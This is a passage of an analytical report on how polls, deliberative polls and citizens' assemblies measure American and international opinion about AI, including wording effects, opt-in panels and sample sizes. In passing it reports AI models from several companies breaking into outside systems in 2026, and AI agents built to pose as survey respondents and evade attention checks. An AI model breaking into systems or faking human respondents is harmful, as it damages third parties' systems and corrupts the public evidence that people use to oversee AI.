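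The model assumes that one rate applies to every mile, which is an important limit. Companies change their software after a crash, so the old record may exaggerate the danger of the new version, although an update can also introduce new faults. Applying the lesson to other AI systems requires the further assumption that they share the flaw. A death caused by one company's car is little evidence about a chatbot's safety. The break-ins of 2026 better support a general conclusion, whether or not anyone was hurt, because they involved models from four companies, which are unlikely to have all made the same unusual mistake.

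Cascades are still possible. The pedestrian's death counts once in the arithmetic, however many articles a person reads about it. Someone who becomes more worried with each repetition of the same story makes the error Kuran and Sunstein describe, even if their first reaction was reasonable.

### Did hacking actually increase?

Fear of AI-assisted hacking is easier to check against experience than most fears about AI. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, conducted with Ipsos in June and September 2026. The share of American adults who reported experiencing a cyber incident did not detectably increase between the polls, although AI models had become better at hacking and AI companies had disclosed break-ins by their models.

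"No detectable increase" doesn't rule out a small one. If 10% of adults had experienced an incident and each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the change would be at least 2.6 points. The polls could easily miss a rise from 10% to 12%, which would mean a fifth more victims. People also can't report incidents they don't know about, such as the theft of their records from a hospital that hasn't discovered it yet.

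Interviews for the second poll took place in September, before most of the autumn's attacks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dated its "marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking from that month. The polls are therefore decent evidence that Americans who became worried over the summer were not reacting to a wave of hacking in their own lives, but they can't show whether those people were wrong to expect one.

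## What does a snapshot poll about AI measure?

Most of the evidence on how opinion changed after Tempe, Sandy Hook and the AI break-ins comes from snapshot polls. Whether these polls show what the public wants depends on how people arrive at their answers.

### The case for polls

A well-run poll gives a night-shift cleaner and the head of an AI company the same weight, which few other channels of political influence do. People with more money and education write to legislators, attend hearings and donate more than others. In *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996), the political scientist Sidney Verba argued that surveys represent people more equally because researchers seek them out. Polls are also cheap enough to repeat every month with the same wording, so they can detect changes that an assembly that meets only once would miss.

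The best evidence that poll answers mean something comes from Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice in identical words over about fifty years. Opinion had not changed significantly on more than half of them. Where it had, Page and Shapiro could usually point to events or new information that gave people a reason to change their minds.

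Many individual answers are careless, but careless answers can cancel out. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have a settled view on whether the government should test AI models before release, 420 in favor and 180 against, and the other 400 answer at random. About 200 of those 400 will say they are in favor, so the poll shows 62% support, although 70% of the people with a view are in favor. If an incident then persuades 60 of the opponents, the poll rises to 68%. The poll understates support among people with a view, but its six-point rise matches the 60 people who changed their minds.

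Careless answers average out in a poll only if they are random. After an incident, uncertain people tend to lean the same way as the news, as Zaller's model implies, so the poll exaggerates how far settled opinion has moved.

### Answers from people who have no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse called answers with no real view behind them "non-attitudes". His *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had gradually changed their minds, the link should have been weaker after four years than after two. Converse concluded that less than a fifth of the sample had firm views on this question,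 and that the rest answered as if tossing a coin.

Under that model, when opinion is evenly divided, the correlation between any two waves equals the share of people with firm views. The Annenberg survey's correlation of 0.64 between its two waves would then mean that about 64% had a firm view of AI's impact and 36% were guessing. A third wave would test this. The guessing explanation would fit if the first and third waves also correlated at about 0.64. A correlation closer to 0.41 (0.64 × 0.64) would mean that people were really changing their minds.

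Christopher Achen replied to Converse in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real views look inconsistent. That could easily happen with polls about AI, because someone who thinks of chatbots in March and data centers in July may answer differently without having changed their mind about either.

Still, some people answer without having a view. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they surveyed gave an opinion on the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975.

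Two polls on the pace of AI suggest that some people who say they are unsure in one poll would pick an answer in another. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were "not sure" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's late September poll, 64% said too quickly, a quarter about right and 8% too slowly, leaving about 3% who gave no answer. That is 13 points fewer without an answer than in Pew's poll, and about 12 points more who said "about right" or "too slowly". Opinion may have shifted in seven months, but it seems more likely that people who would have told Pew they weren't sure picked one of those two answers instead. The share saying "too quickly" was nearly the same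 in both polls, which is a good reason to trust it.

### Slow down or stop?

Polls agree less about what companies should do. Quinnipiac University's September poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The total, 77%, is 13 points higher than the share who answered "too quickly" in AP-NORC's poll the same month. The two samples differ, but some people seem to think that the pace is about right and that companies should slow down anyway. That combination is odd as a settled view, but it makes more sense if "slow down" simply sounded prudent next to "stop".

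Quinnipiac's figures fit CBS News's September finding that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped. But Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the same month that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a pause. The polling firm Data for Progress had asked them about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set rules, and ban AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist being shut down.

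The figures of 30% and more than two-thirds can both be right. Both questions describe a halt that lasts until someone has dealt with safety. The main difference is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose something milder, and many people take a moderate option when there is one. Roser notes that 37% chose the middle answer when Pew asked whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. When a question offers only a pause, people who would like AI to slow down have to support or oppose it, and most of the 47% would presumably support it.

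A campaigner for a pause can therefore cite two-thirds and a lobbyist against one can cite 30%, both accurately. The more useful figure depends on the decision legislators face. If Congress had to vote yes or no on the Sanders and Casar bill, the Data for Progress question would be closer to that choice. As long as legislators can still write something milder, Quinnipiac's question is more useful to them.

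### Safety standards at no visible price

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That phrase is meant to make people weigh a drawback, but most of those who backed the standards would see slower development as a benefit, because 77% of the same respondents had said that companies should slow down or stop. At least 9% of the sample (86 minus 77) supported the standards without having chosen to slow or stop, but the poll shows little else about what people would give up.

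The rest of the question is also easy to agree with. "Independent" and "safety" are both attractive words, and the wording leaves out what the standards would forbid and what would happen to a company that failed them. A question about downsides would have to name some, for example by asking whether people would still want the standards if they delayed a new cancer drug by two years, or if a Chinese company took the lead in the meantime.

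Support for a cautious approach to AI falls in some polls that make people choose, but most people still favor it. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of China, and about eight in ten chose careful. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59% wanted strict regulation in August 2026 and 25% wanted minimal regulation. People disagree more about the details. A Fox News poll in May found broad agreement on regulation but a 51% to 49% split on coordinating with other countries.

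These are different questions, so the difference between 86% and 59% isn't a decline. Together with Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, the answers show that the preference for safety is real, but not that 86% of Americans would accept any particular law.

### Who commissioned the question

Advocacy groups pay for many AI polls and choose what to ask. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Respondents had little apparent reason to say no unless they knew of a reason such a switch might not work. The institute introduced another question, about government testing of AI models, by mentioning cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

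Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) gives a clearer example. The progressive advocacy group asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question included frightening examples and asked only what *could* happen, so it is perhaps striking that more than a third did not say yes. The next question on the published list was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Respondents who had just thought about weapons of mass destruction would be more likely to agree.

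A sponsor can get a number that suits it without distorting anything. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until safety is proven. That is close to the Data for Progress result and far from Quinnipiac's 30%, but the format of the questions could explain most of the gap. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, got its own 86% without a campaign group's help. Reading a poll's question is therefore better protection than checking who paid for it.

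### Who answers, and whether they are people

Most people whom pollsters approach don't answer, and nobody knows what they would have said. The resulting error in a poll is

error = share who don't answer × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure).

Suppose 97% of the people sampled don't answer, which is roughly the rate for Pew's panel when people who never joined or dropped out are counted. If 64% of respondents and 60% of nonrespondents think AI is moving too fast, the poll's figure is 0.97 × 4, or about 3.9 points, too high. If the two groups think alike, nonresponse causes no error, however few people answer. Weighting by age or education helps only when those characteristics explain the difference between the groups. Nonresponse is a particular worry in polls about AI because people who are comfortable answering surveys on a screen may also be more comfortable with AI.

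Opt-in panels add a second problem, since some people join for the money and click through. Roser left them out of his comparison and gives a notorious example. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked its own panel the same question, only 3% did. If the true figure is 3%, about 18% of the young respondents would have to agree with everything, regardless of content, to produce 20%:

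0.82 × 3% + 18% ≈ 20%.

Careless agreement on that scale makes a tiny minority look alarmingly large, but it inflates a large majority much less. The same 18% would raise a true 80% to about 84%. So an opt-in poll finding that most people want AI regulation is more believable than one finding that 15% would welcome an AI takeover.

Several of the most-quoted AI polls use opt-in panels. YouGov selects its respondents from one, and CBS News worked with YouGov on its May 2026 survey. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% told YouGov that month that AI was moving too fast. That is 7 or 8 points above the figures from Pew and AP-NORC, which use probability panels. The dates and possibly the answer options differ too, so the panel may not be the cause. YouGov's figures are safer for measuring change between years than for estimating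 opinion in a single year, because a constant bias cancels out when one year's figure is subtracted from another's.

The newest worry is that some respondents are not people. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), by the political scientist Sean Westwood, describes an AI agent he built to take surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income and background. The agent cost about five cents per survey and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which pollsters use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election.

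It takes more fake respondents to overturn a large majority than a close race, but a small number can still shrink the majority noticeably. If 640 of 1,000 real people think AI is moving too fast, 67 fake respondents who say otherwise bring the figure down from 64% to 60%. At Westwood's price, they would cost $3.35. Anyone comparing that poll with the previous one might report that concern was fading.

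So far, there is more evidence that AI agents can pose as survey respondents than that they do. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (September 2026) compares nine combinations of AI models and the software that lets them operate a web browser. It notes that agents can complete entire studies and evade standard checks, but that researchers still estimate their numbers to be low on most paid survey platforms. One proposed reason is that surveys pay too little to justify the cost and the risk of getting caught. Low pay wouldn't deter someone whose aim is to influence AI policy.

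Human respondents can also paste questions into a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an experiment with 250 participants on two paid platforms, recommends telling people not to use AI, asking whether they did, recording their keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. Probability panels are better protected against outsiders because people can join only by invitation, but an invited member could have an AI agent fill in the questionnaire.

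### Showing people the arguments first

Public consultation surveys try to reduce non-attitudes by giving people information and arguments to consider before they answer. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults online in July and August 2025. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes. It began with a briefing on AI's benefits and the concerns about it, then described a proposal to test AI programs before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as loans, hiring or medical coverage. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, and rated how convincing each one was before giving their verdict on the proposal.

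In the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing one convincing. The most effective opposing argument was that federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests. Since 69% found it convincing, at least 48% of the sample did so and supported the tests anyway. Their support is better evidence of a considered preference than agreement with a phrase about safety. But only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable", so at least 9% of the sample gave it only lukewarm support.

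A consultation survey falls between a snapshot poll and a deliberative poll. Respondents get information and arguments but can't question an expert or hear from someone whose loan an algorithm refused. The Maryland researchers didn't ask respondents what they thought of the tests before showing them the arguments, so nobody can tell whether the arguments changed any minds. The respondents came from opt-in panels. The briefing compared AI tests with drug tests, which most people already accept. Two of the supporting arguments described people wrongly accused of fraud or denied medical care, while the opposing arguments were mostly abstract.

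*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the program's earlier survey of 3,610 registered voters, presented the same ten arguments in February 2024. Each opposing argument was 3 to 10 points more convincing in 2025. Overall support for the tests hardly changed, going from 81% to 79%, but it rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats. Between the surveys, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The proposal's description didn't specify which administration would run the tests, and some respondents may have had this in mind. The second sample also included adults who weren't registered to vote, so this is only a plausible explanation.

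### Do polls create the opinion they report?

Two sociologists objected to polling itself. Herbert Blumer argued in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948) that public opinion forms as interest groups argue, organize and pressure officials, who respond according to each group's strength. He concluded that a poll, which adds up individual opinions and counts them equally, measures something that doesn't operate in politics. In a lecture published in the early 1970s as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, Pierre Bourdieu attacked three of pollsters' assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. On his account, pollsters take questions from politicians and sponsors, ask them of people who had never considered them, and present the answers as the public's will.

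Polls on AI give Bourdieu some support, because most people who tell an interviewer that AI guardrails are important had not been demanding them beforehand. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's main problem themselves, about 1% gave an answer in the category closest to AI.

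The usual reply to Blumer is that he described how influence works, which doesn't settle how it should work. Executives of AI companies have access to the president that most people who worry about AI lack, and counting everyone equally is useful because organized pressure is so unequal. If Bourdieu is right that pollsters create opinion with their questions, different questions should have produced different majorities. But on general attitudes, all five of Roser's surveys found the same thing, more negative views than positive ones. On what to do about AI, however, support for a halt ranged from 30% to more than two-thirds in a single month. So Bourdieu's objection is fairly weak against the finding that Americans are wary of AI and much stronger against the claim that they have chosen a particular policy.

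### What makes a poll result on AI believable

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed this research for the Centre for the Governance of AI and warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. A result deserves more confidence when:

- the pollster publishes the exact question, the question before it and all the answer options;
- people could say that they weren't sure;
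- the question names a realistic cost or alternative, and makes clear who would carry out the policy;
- the sample is a probability sample, or the claim concerns a large majority or a change within the same opt-in panel;
- another pollster with a different sponsor and different wording found much the same;
- any claim that an incident changed opinion rests on several earlier answers to the same question.

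## What changes when a random sample deliberates about AI?

A deliberative poll includes the discussion that the Maryland consultation survey lacked. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the method in the 1980s, wanted to learn what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. His Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University organized or helped organize every AI poll described here, which makes their results easier to compare but leaves few independent checks on them.

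### The procedure, step by step

Meta and the Stanford lab held the first large deliberative poll on AI over a weekend in October 2023 to ask how AI chatbots should behave toward their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked.

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third of them, 5,476 people, were interested in deliberating. The organizers invited 3,974 of these people and kept the other 1,502 as a control group.

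Participants received written and video briefings on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. The proposals covered questions such as whether a chatbot should draw on a user's past conversations and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots. An advisory committee had checked the material. Participants then met by video in 166 small groups of about ten people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software ran the discussions, keeping a queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing and intervening if someone was abusive. Each group then chose the questions it most wanted to ask, and a panel of experts with competing views answered them in front of everyone.

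After the last session, the participants answered the original questions again. So did the controls, who had seen no briefing and joined no discussion. In all, 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 controls completed both surveys. As in any before-and-after comparison, other things may have moved opinion too, so the usual estimate is

effect of deliberating = deliberators' change − controls' change.

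A Norwegian poll illustrates the subtraction. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked participants whether the authorities should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners get parole. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the national population registry, and 207 took part in June or September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Of these, 118 discussed AI, while the other 89, the control group, discussed carbon capture and storage. Each event lasted five hours (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*).

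The paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Support for using AI to settle refugees rose from 4.28 to 5.22 among the people who discussed AI, and from 4.19 to 4.26 among the controls. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' changes, 0.95 − 0.07, or 0.88 points. The same calculation gives 0.80 for sick leave and 0.97 for parole. On parole, the people who discussed AI went from slightly against (3.58) to slightly in favor (4.49).

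### People usually became more favorable to AI

Meta and the Stanford lab held further forums in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 forum was about AI agents and had nearly 900 participants in five countries and 1,033 controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The 2025 forum was about AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. It had 319 participants in the United States and a separate group of about 250 in India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) combined answers about everyday life, work and personal life into one measure of whether people thought AI had a positive impact on them:

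| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +9 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +5 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +5 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +12 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +12 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +12 |
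| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9 |

These are the participants' changes before subtracting the controls' changes, so they may partly reflect the news or the effect of answering the same questions twice. But the figure rose in all ten samples, and the rise was negligible only in South Africa.

The American rows show that deliberation did not fully offset the decline in the general mood between 2023 and 2025. Participants in the 2025 forum started 11.6 points lower than those in 2023 and finished at 47.2%, slightly below where the 2023 group had started. The decline is probably real, because the margin of error for the difference between the two starting figures is about 7.4 points with samples of 393 and 319, or nearly 10 with weighting like Annenberg's.

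Some of the increase after deliberating may come from using chatbots rather than discussing them. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys in 2023. Participants in Spain and the United States also became more critical in one respect, with agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rising by more than 11 points.

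Participants also learned some things much better than others. In the American wearables forum, the share who could pick the right description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% before the event to 79% after it, and the share who knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is rose from 38% to 55%. But the share who knew what kind of data large language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%. When organizers call the final answers "informed", that mostly means people had learned the vocabulary and heard the main arguments.

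### They also became stricter about rules

The wearables forum has the most detailed results on policy preferences. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the lab grouped the ratings into support, opposition and a middle category.

| Proposal on AI glasses | Support, before → after | Opposition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| They capture content only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% |
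| They decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% |
| No rules on use in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% |
| No rules on use in private | 46.8% → 45.4% | 36.1% → 41.4% |
| Governments decide about use in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% |
| They choose what to capture but ask permission first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% |

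The same people who became more positive about AI in their own lives also turned against letting others wear AI glasses in public without rules. This difference between attitude and policy preference is a good reason not to read a more favorable attitude as permission. But after deliberating, 68% thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms, rather than have the government write the rules.

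The average ratings in the last three rows did not change significantly. In the last row, support and opposition both grew because the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 4%. Deliberation seems to have helped people without a view form one, and they divided about evenly between support and opposition. Converse identified this lack of opinions as a problem in ordinary polls.

Participants in other forums set similar conditions on their support. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, reports that participants in 2024 were positive about AI agents but wanted consent, transparency and control over what the agents did. In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) joined the lab in a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative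 Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to get a person's approval before finalizing anything.

Governments have commissioned these events too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* describes how Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs brought together 447 citizens online in March 2024 to discuss AI and false information. One of their four topics was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision of them.

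### What a sample of 202 can detect

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Participants discussed AI in hiring and other workplace matters, health care, and housing, as well as the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use it. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67.

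Suppose the lab had questioned the national groups only once, after the event. The margin of error for the difference between them would be

0.98 × √(1/202 + 1/273) ≈ 9.1 points.

If 60% of the controls and 67% of the deliberators backed a proposal, chance alone could explain the gap. For the Colorado groups, the margin of error is about 18 points, so only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

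Questioning the same people before and after is more precise, because someone who gives the same answer twice adds nothing to the uncertainty. If a share s of the group switches sides between the surveys, the margin for the net change among n people is about 1.96 × √(s/n). The correlation of 0.64 between Annenberg's two waves would correspond to about 18% of people switching on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. With that figure,

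1.96 × √(0.18/202) ≈ 5.9 points.

For the 2023 forum's 393 American participants, the formula gives a margin of 4.2 points. This is consistent with the forum's results, since Chang and colleagues found the 4.6-point rise in positive views statistically significant. With two separate samples of 393, a significant result would have required a difference of 7 points.

Subtracting the control group's change adds back some uncertainty, since the controls' answers vary too. The margin for the national Colorado groups becomes 1.96 × √(0.18/202 + 0.18/273), or 7.7 points. If more than a quarter of people in both groups switched sides, the margin would be wider than the 9.1 points from a single survey. Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so the gain in precision may be modest.

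The first survey is still useful because participants and controls may differ from the start. Before deliberation in the wearables forum, controls rated two of the proposals about 0.8 points higher than participants did. If researchers had surveyed people only afterwards, they would have counted those gaps as effects of deliberation.

### Sponsors, agendas and people who say no

A company that pays for a forum on its own products has an interest in the result. The briefing materials are the obvious place for bias, and outsiders check them. Two nonprofits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, helped vet those for the forum on AI agents. But an outside reviewer can spot a one-sided argument more easily than a missing question. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users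 see the most value in them. The American wearables results cover who should control AI glasses and where people may use them, but not whether companies should sell them. Bourdieu objected to the choice of questions in polls, and deliberation doesn't remove that problem.

The Norwegian poll suggests that company funding isn't necessary for a favorable shift. The Research Council of Norway funded the poll, according to the project's own page, fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, and support for AI rose by almost a point. But Fishkin and his Stanford colleague Alice Siu co-authored the study, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

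Fewer than 1 in 100 of the Norwegians the researchers invited from the registry took part. Participants resembled the population in age, sex and income, except that too few were over 70. However, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants. Weighting the results by age, sex and county barely changed them, and it couldn't correct for education. That could matter, because graduates' and non-graduates' attitudes shifted differently in Baumann and colleagues' Swiss surveys. Deliberation may still shift both groups similarly, but a sample with so many graduates can't establish that.

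The organizers of Meta's 2023 forum drew participants and controls from the same pool of interested people, which should have made the two groups similar. But 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Deliberating for a weekend takes more commitment than answering a questionnaire, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in ways that affect how their opinions change.

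### Group influence and the software moderator

*When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* reports an experiment that seated participants at tables at random during town halls in 19 American cities in June 2010. The way they influenced one another did not fit the pattern of extremism that critics of small-group discussion predict. Those critics, notably Cass Sunstein, have argued that people talking to one another tend to conform or become more extreme.

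Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tested for conformity in two of Meta's forums, the one on chatbots and an earlier one on virtual worlds with 6,342 participants in 32 countries. They used a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure whether people's ratings stayed in the same order relative to one another. If three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before deliberating and 4, 6 and 9 afterwards, every pair is still in the same order and tau is 1. If they rate it 6, 3 and 9 afterwards, one of the three pairs has swapped and tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The order changed more among deliberators than among controls on 97% of the questions in one forum and 93% in the other.

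Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people were weighing the arguments, since people drifting together toward the average would keep their order. But the order across the whole forum would also be scrambled if members of one group persuaded each other to support a proposal and members of another persuaded each other to oppose it, even though everyone had gone along with their own group. The researchers' analysis of a third event, in which 617 students discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 groups, gives some support to this second explanation. The more support people voiced in a group, the more its members moved toward support, including those who had not spoken on the topic. The link was stronger where speakers gave reasons for their views, as one would hope, but people in a different group would have heard different reasons.

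Random assignment to many rooms should keep this from biasing the overall result much, because opinions shift in different directions in different rooms. But differences between rooms do make the result less precise. With ten people per room, if those differences accounted for a tenth of the variation in how far people moved, the 5.9-point margin for 202 participants would grow to about 8 points.

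A separate worry is that an AI-assisted system moderates the meetings, which could itself affect what participants think of AI. In the American wearables forum, more than 90% of participants agreed that the moderator gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Neither figure shows whether a smoothly run meeting made people think better of AI. The best evidence on that comes from the Norwegian poll, where a control group deliberated on carbon capture under the same arrangements. Their support for government use of AI hardly changed, so what people heard about AI seems to have mattered more than the moderating software.

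### Could a chatbot do the same?

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people. The study took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum, and had 4,088 paid participants each talk with one of six AI models. Three quarters of them discussed one policy topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel as a control group.

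Proposals that gained support in deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the chats, but not in the conversations about travel. This is mildly reassuring about deliberative polls, because the chatbot users had no sponsor's briefing and no group to conform to. It also suggests that much of the change comes simply from hearing the main arguments. The agreement is weaker evidence on chatbot policy, where AI models may favor the same answers as AI companies.

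The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the deliberative polls but did not narrow in the chats. Perhaps the gap narrows only when people hear the other side from someone who believes it. But the polls and the chats also had different participants and dates, so Hewitt and colleagues' comparison can't show that this is the reason.

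### Do the shifts last?

The best evidence on whether changes of opinion last after deliberation comes from outside AI. In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues gathered 523 Americans for "America in One Room", a national deliberation on issues including immigration and the economy. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that some positions shifted by 40 points, as when Republicans gave up hard-line positions on immigration, while the control group's positions hardly changed. The researchers combined the 26 most divisive questions into a single score and surveyed people again ten months later. By late 2020, the deliberators had mostly returned to their original policy positions.

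That resembles the way support for gun laws fades after a mass shooting. Zaller's account would explain both, since people forget the arguments they heard over a weekend once they return to their usual news and company. The shift may still have been worthwhile, since a jury's verdict is still valid after the jurors forget the evidence. But a legislature that adopts a deliberative poll's recommendations can't assume that even the participants will still agree with them a year later. None of the AI polls seems to have questioned its participants again after several months.

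### Deliberating before and after an incident

Nobody seems to have held a deliberative poll on AI both before and after an incident. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, a list of the lab's AI projects, includes none built around an incident. Japan held a deliberative poll on energy in 2012, but only after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

A proper study would have to begin in a month without an incident. Researchers could recruit 900 people from a probability panel and randomly divide them into three groups of 300. The first would deliberate right away, the second only if an incident occurred, and the third never. Everyone would answer the same questions at the start, within two weeks of the incident and six months later, and the second group would also answer them straight after deliberating.

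If support for halting AI development rose from 30% to 45% in the third group after an incident, but only from 34% to 38% in the first, deliberating beforehand would have reduced the reaction by 11 points. With 300 people in each group and 18% of them switching sides, the margin of error for that comparison is about 7 points. The second group would help show whether the reaction was reasonable. If its support for a halt fell back to about 30% after deliberating, the surge probably reflected alarm that faded with discussion. If it stayed at 45%, people would have heard the counterarguments and still thought they had learned something from the incident.

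The study would be expensive, and some of the 900 would drop out while waiting for an incident that might not come for years. The organizers would also have to write a balanced briefing within weeks of the incident, while the facts were still in dispute.

A rougher version is possible now, because 503 people discussed AI agents in November 2025, eight months before AI companies began disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems. The Stanford lab could ask them the same questions again, along with people who never deliberated. In *People Shaping AI*, Siu also announced a second industry forum for 2026. If it repeats the 2025 questions, it can show whether new participants start out more wary than the 2025 participants did. Meta sponsored the first forum and has since acknowledged a break-in by one of its own models, so someone other than Meta ought to write the briefing on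 the break-ins.

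## What have citizens' assemblies on AI produced?

Citizens' assemblies are smaller and longer than deliberative polls, and they end with a joint text that members write and vote on. Participants in the Stanford forums rated proposals that others had drafted. Assembly members usually start from a broad question and write their own proposals, so they can ask for things a pollster would not have thought to include. But assemblies seldom produce before-and-after percentages on fixed proposals, and compromise wording can hide disagreement.

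### The Swiss assembly, from letters to proposals

In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly with the University of Geneva for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents each stage of recruitment. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and each got a letter with a questionnaire about AI and an invitation to the assembly. People at 734 of the addresses (10.5%) answered the questionnaire, and 177 of them (2.5% of the addresses) were willing and available for all four days. A lottery then picked 40 of the 177, with the odds weighted to make the group more representative of the population.

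University graduates made up 44% of questionnaire respondents but 49% of those who volunteered for the assembly, while the most right-leaning group made up 11% of respondents but 7% of volunteers. The weighted lottery reduced graduates to 37.5% of the final group and raised the most right-leaning group to 8%, or three people. But it could correct only for characteristics the organizers had asked about. People who give up two weekends to discuss AI are probably more interested in public affairs than most, and the organizers noted that members voted regularly in Switzerland's referendums.

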